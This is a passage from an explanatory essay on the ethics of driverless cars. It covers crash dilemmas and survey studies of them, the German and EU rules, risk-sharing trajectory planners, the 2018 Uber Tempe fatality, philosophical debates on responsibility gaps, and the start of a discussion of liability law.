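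A bad crash could also set the technology back. Koopman thinks Waymo's first clearly at-fault death would threaten the company's existence and perhaps the industry's, and Cruise lost its permits within weeks of one of its cars dragging a pedestrian. Kalra and Groves's case for early deployment is weaker if deploying early makes such a crash more likely and the public reaction then delays better cars for years. Waymo's reported safety record is well beyond their 10% threshold, so the main question for its present city service is how fast to expand into conditions it has little data on.

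Critics also expect driverless cars to increase total driving. Koopman says countries should count road deaths per person instead of per mile, since enough extra driving would cancel the gain from safer miles. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. That is the wrong test, because the benefit depends on how many human-driven miles its cars replace.

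Waymo's cars have about 18% of the injury-crash risk per mile of human-driven cars, so they reduce injury crashes if more than about 18 of every 100 miles they drive replace human driving. If half of those 100 miles are driven without passengers, more than about 36% of the miles with passengers have to replace car trips. A service that mostly replaced private cars and taxis would easily exceed that share, but one that drew most of its passengers from buses, bicycles and walking might not.

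## What should the car do when it cannot avoid all harm?

A driverless car that crashes far less often than people do may still face a crash it can't avoid. Suppose one carrying a single passenger comes round a bend and there are ten people in the road, too close for it to stop. It can stay in its lane and kill them, or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. This is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In her example, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. A person driving the car would act on instinct, but the developers of a driverless car could decide years in advance, through how they program or train its software.

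### Whom people want the car to save

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked Americans about this question. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. But when participants imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect them.

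People also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, and said they would be much less likely to buy a car under one. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying safer cars, and a rough calculation supports them. In the earlier example, early deployment of cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented 800 of 8,000 deaths a year. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 8,000 deaths came from a true dilemma, and the law prevented half of those. The law would save four lives a year, and a two-day delay would cancel one year's benefit. The one in 1,000 is invented, but even at ten times that rate, a delay of under three weeks would do the same.

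The answers about which car people would buy are weaker evidence, because participants were imagining a product that nobody could buy. Robotaxi passengers don't choose the car's software, and they are also pedestrians for part of the day.

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, asked similar questions on a much larger scale. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and users clicked on the one they thought was better. Each outcome killed between one and five characters, who could include a baby, a doctor, a homeless person or a dog.

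Most of the dilemmas tested one of six differences between the groups: number, age, sex, fitness, social status, or species (humans or pets). The software also randomly varied which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate each factor's effect separately.

Users most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters survived roughly 75% of the time and old characters roughly 25%, a difference of 49 percentage points. Users also tended to save people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people, and women. They only slightly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers.

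Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their users' answers. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for saving women. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

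Participants chose to visit the website, so they do not represent any country's population. They also knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, which Awad and colleagues concede is technologically unrealistic.

### Do people want cars to choose by age or sex?

The Moral Machine website did not let users choose to treat everyone the same. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave one group of British and American participants a forced choice and another group the extra option of treating both lives equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of the group with the extra option chose equal treatment. Between children and the elderly, about 80% of that group chose equal treatment.

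In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although it could equally have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell on several questions, but it was still 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for social status. The exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to save the people who obeyed it.

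Awad and colleagues also let 585,531 of their users state their preferences directly on sliders, with equal treatment in the middle. Most preferences remained, including the one for the young, but the preference for people of high status disappeared. But the sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answers.

In both the slider results and Bigman and Gray's surveys, most people want equal treatment regardless of sex, fitness and status. The results differ on age, and neither method is reliable enough to settle that question. People can also understand equal treatment in different ways. If a car must hit either one person or five, equal treatment could mean giving each group the same chance, or counting each life the same and saving the five. Paulo and Bigman therefore propose the idea of impartiality instead.

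Researchers still train software on choices like these. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving policy that learns from human preferences between crash outcomes and was evaluated on 200 human-annotated collision scenarios. If the people supplying the preferences can't choose equal treatment, the policy will learn a ranking they might reject if asked directly.

### The German and European rules

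The 2017 rules of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving put human life above animals and property and forbid any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The ban on distinguishing by age conflicts with the preference for sparing the young among participants in the Moral Machine experiment.

The commission also banned "offsetting" victims against each other, yet said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It explained this apparent contradiction by comparing the programming to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, and it lowers everyone's risk. Suppose six people know that five of them will be standing together and one alone, but not who will be alone. If the car is heading for the group, each person has a five in six chance of being hit if it stays on course,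 but a one in six chance if it is programmed to turn towards the smaller group.

The argument works only if everyone's risk falls equally, which the commission made a condition. But road users often know which group they will be in. Someone who cycles to work alone would nearly always be the smaller group, so a rule of hitting the fewest people could raise her risk. The commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. When several people are already in imminent danger, choosing the fewest deaths seemed reasonable to it, but its members could not agree and asked for more study.

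Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves, but that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. It also concluded that nobody can program a car's decisions in true dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted part of this by requiring cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

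In its 2020 report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a European Commission expert group instead treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk, and called them rare and not the most urgent problem. In its view, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. Under this test, the main question in the Santa Monica crash would be how fast the Waymo car was going before the child appeared. But a slower car would have avoided almost any crash, so the test depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable earlier action.

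### Does the dilemma mislead?

Several philosophers think the trolley problem is a poor guide to driverless cars. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that it differs from the real problem in three ways. It involves one person deciding on the spot, whereas companies, regulators and the public can plan a car's response in advance. It sets aside moral and legal responsibility, which matter a great deal after a real crash. Its outcomes are certain, but a car can only estimate probabilities. Johannes Himmelreich added in 2018 that a car with enough control to determine whom it hits would usually have enough to avoid the crash. He thought ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a blocked view, deserved more attention. He also saw deciding how cars should behave as a political problem, because people who disagree about ethics need rules they can all accept.

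In 2020, Geoff Keeling argued that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen, because a simplified case can isolate one morally relevant factor, much as an experiment does. He also argued that judgements about these cases still matter for a car that learns to drive, because its designers decide what it is trained to prioritise.

Himmelreich's point about control can be checked with the grip figures for stopping distances. Moving a car w metres sideways with all its grip takes √(2w/μg) seconds, so at speed v it covers v√(2w/μg) metres of road. For a move of 2 metres:

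| Road and speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 50 km/h | 12 m | 10 m |
| Dry, 100 km/h | 49 m | 20 m |
| Ice, 50 km/h | 98 m | 28 m |

A car can choose between hitting someone and swerving only if the person is too close for it to stop but far enough away for it to swerve. On a dry road at 50 km/h, that range is about 2 metres long, and a car that brakes will hit anyone in it at 22 km/h or less. Below about 40 km/h on a dry road, braking needs less room than swerving. Himmelreich is therefore right about dry city streets. The range grows to 30 metres at 100 km/h on a dry road and 70 metres at 50 km/h on ice, so dilemmas are possible on fast or slippery roads. These figures assume perfect use of the tyres' grip, and a car sliding on ice is unlikely to control where it goes.

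Nyholm and Smids's point about certainty is the strongest of these objections. A car that swerves to save five people may have misjudged whether they were in danger or mistaken a sign for a person. Nyholm and Smids's point about responsibility is a good reason not to turn snap judgements into policy, but a policy is still needed.

Keeling is right that learning to drive doesn't avoid moral choices. The policy in Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) learns in a simulator, where someone had to decide that it would lose 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and earn 25 for arriving. Li and Okhrin too, however, think that extreme dilemmas distract from everyday decisions, and the useful lesson from trolley cases may be modest. A rule such as "brake hard and stay in your lane unless the way beside you is clear" would settle most dilemmas without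 ranking anyone, and other road users could predict what the car would do.

### Sharing small risks

A car that passes a cyclist divides a small risk between the cyclist, its passenger and oncoming drivers every time it chooses how much room to leave. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that makes this division explicit. Many times during a drive, it generates a set of possible paths and calculates the risk that each path creates for each road user:

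risk = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision, which comes from a neural network's prediction of where the others will go, and H is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who, with the bicycle, weighs 90 kilograms and is moving at 5. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. An S-shaped curve, which the team fitted to American crash records, converts Δv into the probability of a serious injury. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The harm estimate ignores age and sex.

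The risk part of a path's cost combines four principles:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them, so it penalises unequal treatment. J_M is the worst harm the path could cause, however unlikely. J_R gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The weights w set the importance of each principle. The planner uses a path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if there is no alternative. It also takes time and comfort into account, but only while an acceptable path exists.

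Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist with another car approaching in the opposite lane. The risks below are invented and in millionths:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Pass wide, near the centre line | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

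If the car has to pass the cyclist, it should pass close to minimise average risk but wide to equalise risk. Weighting the two principles equally gives the close pass a score of 10 and the wide pass 5, where lower is better, so the car passes wide. It passes close only if equality has less than a sixth of the weight of average risk. Avoiding the worst harm also favours passing close, because a head-on collision is worse than hitting the cyclist.

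Waiting has a better combined score than either way of passing. The equality principle alone would still favour the wide pass, even though it is more dangerous for all three people, so nobody should use that principle by itself. A maximum acceptable risk of 4 millionths per person would rule out both ways of passing. The choice then depends on how many seconds of the passenger's time are worth a few millionths of risk to a cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum to public debate.

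The responsibility term is the most questionable part. It is meant partly to deter pedestrians who would step out because they know the car will stop. But a planner that ignores age could discount the safety of a nine-year-old who runs into the road as much as that of a reckless adult. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the discount below 100% and admit that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

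### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The ethical planner gave the car about the same risk as the selfish one, and gave other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, much less. The simulated crashes were less conclusive, since the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The difference in risk is also partly a result of the test's design, because the test measured risk with the same formula that the ethical planner minimised. The other road users never reacted to the car, and the team left the responsibility term out of the test.

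Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise that planner for calculating risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver doesn't know it is there. Their own planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move and averages the car's risk with everyone else's. They also say the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly a collision hurts each side. This seems unfair, because the earlier planner's harm formula includes both masses.

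In 683 simulated scenarios, the car faced 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than it would have with a selfish planner, and the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A planner that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger for little extra benefit. The result is encouraging, but the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated drivers did not react to the car.

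All of these planners depend on perception. Li and Okhrin assume that their policy receives accurate information about everyone nearby, and Geisslinger and colleagues account only for uncertainty about where other road users will go. If fog hides a cyclist from the sensors, the planner leaves the cyclist out of its calculation and can't protect them, however fair its weights are.

### Breaking a rule and slowing down in fog

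Ordinary driving also involves conflicts between safety, progress and the law. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the lane and the line beside it is solid. The European group's report treats traffic rules as a means to safety and suggests that lawmakers can change the rule, a person can decide whether to break it, or the car can break it if it can explain why, leaving the courts to judge. The car might, for example, mount a kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. But the group rejects comfort and efficiency as justifications, so the car couldn't cross the line just to get past the lorry. Changing the rule works better here, and Britain's Highway Code already lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.

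Letting software decide when to break a rule is risky, as Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests. A car that enters a closed lane to avoid a slow lorry may reduce its own risk while endangering road workers. The car therefore needs to estimate the risk to people it may not have detected before it breaks a rule.

In fog, slowing down also moves risk from one person to another. Suppose a car on a wet road can detect obstacles 25 metres ahead and takes half a second to start braking. It can stop in time from about 48 km/h. A human driver behind, doing 80 km/h, sees the car from 40 metres away and takes 1.5 seconds to react. He then has to brake only gently, at about 1.5 metres per second squared. If the car slows to 30 km/h, he has to brake at 5.0 metres per second squared, slightly more than wet tyres can manage, and he hits it. Going slower protects a pedestrian in the road but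 endangers the people in both cars, so the safest speed depends on who else is likely to be there. Leaving the road before the fog thickens would avoid the trade-off.

### Have dilemmas delayed driverless cars?

There is no sign that any regulator or company has held back driverless cars because of crash dilemmas. California's orders against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026 concerned other failings, as do the American federal investigations. Germany has a legal rule on dilemmas, but it is a condition for allowing driverless cars on the road.

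The closest a company has come to trouble over the issue was probably in 2016, when a Mercedes-Benz safety manager appeared to say that its future cars would put their occupants first. After an outcry, the company said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives.

Bonnefon and colleagues' prediction that people would be reluctant to buy cars required to sacrifice their passengers remains untested, because no government has imposed such a rule. Many people ride in Waymo's cars, evidently without needing to know whom the car would save. That could change after a widely publicised death. Awad and colleagues expected a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed children in a dilemma. The crash that has most damaged a driverless car company so far, Cruise's in San Francisco, involved no such choice.

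## Who is morally responsible when software was driving?

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

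### The last six seconds

The sensors worked. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph on a dry, lit road, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software then kept changing its mind about what it had detected:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
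|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

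Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to rule out a false alarm and let the driver, Vasquez, take over, but it gave her no alert during that second. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable. After the second passed, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. It was traveling at 39 mph on impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

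The delay probably mattered less than the software's errors in the four seconds before it. If the car had braked at the software's maximum as soon as it registered the emergency, and the brakes had reached full force at once, it would have hit Herzberg at a little under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more.

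Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

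### The driver and the company

Vasquez's account streamed a television talent show, *The Voice*, on her phone throughout the drive. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

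Her lawyers, however, said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). If so, Uber's messaging program was part of the distraction, though Uber banned phone use at the wheel.

Uber's management had also removed several safeguards. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Its cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The company had no safety division. Yet it knew that drivers used their phones, because it had caught 18 doing so in under a year and dismissed nine.

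Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes the pressure behind these decisions, including former employees' recollections of leaders telling them to "crush miles". Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to ask for a second person in every car. He also suggested that a much smaller fleet would have fewer accidents. Uber said that cost had played no part in its move to a single driver.

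Research on automation shows that people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. This is why removing the second person was so risky. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the car had asked her to take over only once that night. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

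### Who answered for Herzberg's death?

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation, but the office gave no reasons (Jones Day, 2019). In *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith warned against reading the decision as an exoneration. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter.

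In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez alone, for negligent homicide. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates criticised the charges for leaving out her employer, Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone.

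The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Visual Expert, an accident analyst's website, argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own evidence about how badly people supervise automation. The objection is strong against anyone who expects perfect vigilance, but it is weaker in this case because the driver's television show started before the car reached a public road, so her inattention was not a lapse brought on by a long, dull drive.

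### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition is that the person could have prevented the harm or made it less likely. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, that their conduct risked causing it. A person can meet both conditions well before the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he still deserves blame because he chose to drink before driving.

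Vasquez meets both conditions. She could have watched the road, and her training had covered jaywalkers and the ban on phones. Her control was weaker than an ordinary driver's, because she had to notice, without any warning from the software, that it was about to fail. This lowers her share of the blame but does not remove it.

Uber's managers also meet them, at an earlier point. They decided how many people sat in each car and how often anyone checked the recordings, and they knew that drivers were breaking the phone rule. The company also trained its drivers to look out for jaywalkers, so it must have known its cars could encounter them, yet its software did not account for them.

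The engineers are harder to judge. The person who chose the one-second delay may have assumed that an alert driver and a second employee would be there to catch the error, and the person who removed the second employee may have assumed that the software was improving. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, each may have known too little to deserve much blame, even if the result is appalling.

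The software controlled the brakes, but it did not understand that it was endangering anyone, and punishment would mean nothing to it. The blame for Herzberg's death therefore belongs to several people, and the criminal courts punished one of them. A death for which nobody deserves blame is a harder case for philosophers.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described that case in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

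1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over its behaviour and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns from data can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could control or foresee.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. So machines that learn will cause some harms for which nobody deserves blame, even though the harms seem to call for it.

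Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they can't control what it learns or chooses. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths.

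That last step doesn't apply easily to cars. People already accept that some road deaths are nobody's fault, as when a careful driver's tyre bursts. A driverless car that killed fewer people than human drivers do could be worth having even if nobody was to blame for some of its crashes.

The second premise is the most doubtful when applied to cars. Waymo could not have predicted that one of its cars would enter a particular closed lane on a particular night, but after the spring of 2026 it knew that its cars sometimes entered closed lanes. A factory owner who knowingly releases a poison deserves blame for the resulting illnesses, even without knowing who will fall ill. Foreseeing a kind of failure is normally enough for blame, so the argument covers only kinds of failure that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Some such failures are likely because of the long tail of rare situations.

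### More than one gap

John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots will create a retribution gap. People who have been wronged want the wrongdoer to be punished as he deserves, and compensation doesn't satisfy that wish. If robots cause more of the harm, more victims will look for a culprit and find no one who deserves punishment. Danaher warned that the public might then turn on a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. Another possible response is to rely less on retribution, which some philosophers would welcome.

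Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps in 2021. Each can exist without the others, as the following examples from driving show:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A well-tested car fails in a way nobody could have anticipated |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to those it affected | Engineers can't say why an end-to-end model swerved |
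| Public accountability | An institution that has to explain itself to the public | A company keeps its account of a fatal crash confidential |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm | A test programme has no safety manager |

The last of these describes Uber in 2018 well, even though Uber's crash had no culpability gap. Narrowing one gap can also leave another open. For example, an insurer may pay promptly after a crash without anyone explaining to the family why the car did not brake.

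Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is "meaningful human control". A system should respond to the reasons that matter to people, such as the safety of a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. At least one person involved in designing or using it should understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. The Uber car failed the first requirement because its software could not respond properly to such a pedestrian. Vasquez had the formal responsibility that the second requires, but controlled little except the steering wheel and the pedals.

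### Sharing responsibility and supervising machines

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin (2015) argued that users of self-driving cars can have a duty to intervene only for as long as people can realistically do so. Even without that duty, everyone who uses such a car exposes others to a small risk, and whose car kills someone is a matter of luck. They thought it would be unfair to blame the unlucky user, so they proposed that all users share responsibility for the risk, for example through a tax or compulsory insurance.

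This account explains well who might owe compensation, but it doesn't cover negligence by the company. Riders in Uber's programme had no influence over the one-second delay. The account also suits private owners better than robotaxi passengers, who choose neither the software nor the route and may take only one trip a year.

In a 2018 paper on human-robot collaboration, Sven Nyholm argued that a car does not act independently, but is like a subordinate who makes many decisions alone under a human supervisor's direction. In his view, responsibility depends on who sets the car's goals, monitors its performance and can stop or update it. Much of that supervision falls to the driver in a car with driver assistance, and to the company in a driverless car.

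The comparison fits a modern fleet well, since Waymo monitors its cars, sends them new software and can take all of them off freeways within a day. But supervisors don't deserve blame for everything their subordinates do. If an employee with a spotless record suddenly attacks a customer, the manager may have done nothing wrong. Nyholm's argument therefore identifies who should answer for a crash and correct the fault, which is more than Matthias allowed. Whether they also deserve blame still depends on what they knew and could control.

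### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

Daniel Tigard objected in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the argument treats responsibility too narrowly. Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, demanding their reasons or imposing consequences. People can demand reasons from a company whose engineers did nothing blameworthy, and can change a machine's behaviour without supposing it feels guilt. Tigard is right that such practices can close the accountability gaps in the table, but they don't give Danaher's victims a wrongdoer to punish.

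The first of two challenges Peter Königs raised in 2022 is to say exactly when a responsibility gap exists. If a human in the machine's place would not have deserved blame either, the harm is just an accident. For example, there is no gap when a child runs out too late for any careful driver to stop. On this test, the best candidates for a gap are mistakes for which people would blame a human driver, such as passing a stopped school bus. A self-driving fleet may still make some of these mistakes even if it crashes far less often than human drivers.

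His second challenge is to say why a gap would be bad. One common answer is that companies will be careless if nobody can be blamed, but they can still face lawsuits, fines and the loss of permits. This reply seems right about incentives, provided regulators use their powers. But it leaves out the families, who may want an admission of wrongdoing as well as safer cars. The real disagreement between Königs and Danaher is whether that wish deserves weight.

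Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either nobody did wrong or the people who built, sold or regulated it deserve blame indirectly. They see the problem as a "control gap", which arises when a machine is less safe than it ought to be. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024) instead question whether responsibility requires full control over one's actions and full insight into one's reasons, since people often lack both and others still hold them responsible. In their view, a machine differs from a person because it isn't vulnerable to the people it harms, whose anger can't hurt it or move it to do better.

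### The moral crumple zone

Danaher feared scapegoats, and in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how they arise. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system's failure, despite having had only limited control over it, and so protects the system.

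Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it was losing cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators estimated it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also put off fixing a filter that had been causing trouble for weeks. Early news coverage mostly blamed human error.

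Elish's article, published before prosecutors charged Vasquez, opens with the Tempe crash. The case only partly fits her idea of a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on false information, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road but was not looking at it. She deserved some blame, but too much of it fell on her and too little on the people who had set up the test.

Supervised driving is also a mixed case. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people, and prosecutors later charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter. A driver who is texting and lets the car run a red light meets both conditions for blame. Drivers need seconds to take over, so the case against them is much weaker when the software fails suddenly in glare and gives no warning until just before impact, as in the Tesla crashes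 NHTSA is investigating. A company that encourages people to trust its software, and after a crash points to their duty to supervise it, is using the driver to shield itself from blame.

Surveys suggest that the public tends to blame the human driver. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more than the machine. Niek Beckers and colleagues found in 2022 that people blamed drivers of partly automated cars for crashes even when they recognised that the drivers had little chance of preventing them. The cases were invented, but a jury may well reason the same way.

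Remote staff could be the next people blamed for failures they had little control over. Suppose a car requests confirmation that a coned-off lane is open, a staff member glances at the video and says yes, and the car hits a road worker. The log would show that she gave the wrong answer, but the company chose the question, the camera view, the number of staff and how long each had to reply. If she had 15 seconds and 30 cars waiting, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload. If she had instead answered without looking at the video, she would deserve a substantial share.

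### When nobody is on board

Arguments about inattentive drivers lose most of their force when the driver's seat is empty. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that users share responsibility is also weaker, because the company decides where and when its cars drive, regardless of who is riding in them.

When a car has no driver, the company has nearly all the control, so Nyholm's account fits better than Matthias's. Matthias's argument may seem stronger only because there is no obvious person left to blame. The company also learns from every car in its fleet, so the same failure should not surprise it twice. Waymo had little excuse for being surprised by closed lanes in the autumn of 2026. It may not have been negligent, because it had tried to fix the fault. But it knew the risk and chose to return to freeways, so it can't claim that it had no control.

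Philosophers disagree about whether a company can itself deserve blame. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can, if it forms its own judgements through settled procedures and can act on them. On that view, Uber could be blameworthy for a reckless test programme even if every employee had only a small part in it. The many-hands problem would then rarely mean that nobody was to blame for a death. Sceptics reply that a company has no feelings and that punishing it harms shareholders and staff, many of whom did nothing wrong.

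A real gap in responsibility could still arise if a careful company tested a driverless car well and the car then killed someone through a kind of failure that nobody had reason to expect. It would be unfair to blame the company's engineers or the last employee who answered the car's request for help. The company would still owe the family an explanation and a correction to the software, and the law may require it to pay without proof of fault.

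## Who pays after a crash?

People injured in a crash can be compensated before anyone establishes who was to blame. After an ordinary crash in the United States, the injured person usually claims on the at-fault driver's insurance, and most claims end in a settlement. A driverless car has no driver, so the injured person claims against the company that runs or built it. If the car was using driver assistance, they can claim against the driver, the maker or both. A claim against the maker matters most after a serious injury, because many states require drivers to carry only $25,000 to $50,000 of insurance for one person's injuries.

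### Negligence and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. Skipping a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. In a claim against a driverless car company, the careless act would usually be a decision by its staff, such as sending cars back onto freeways before they could reliably recognise closed lanes.

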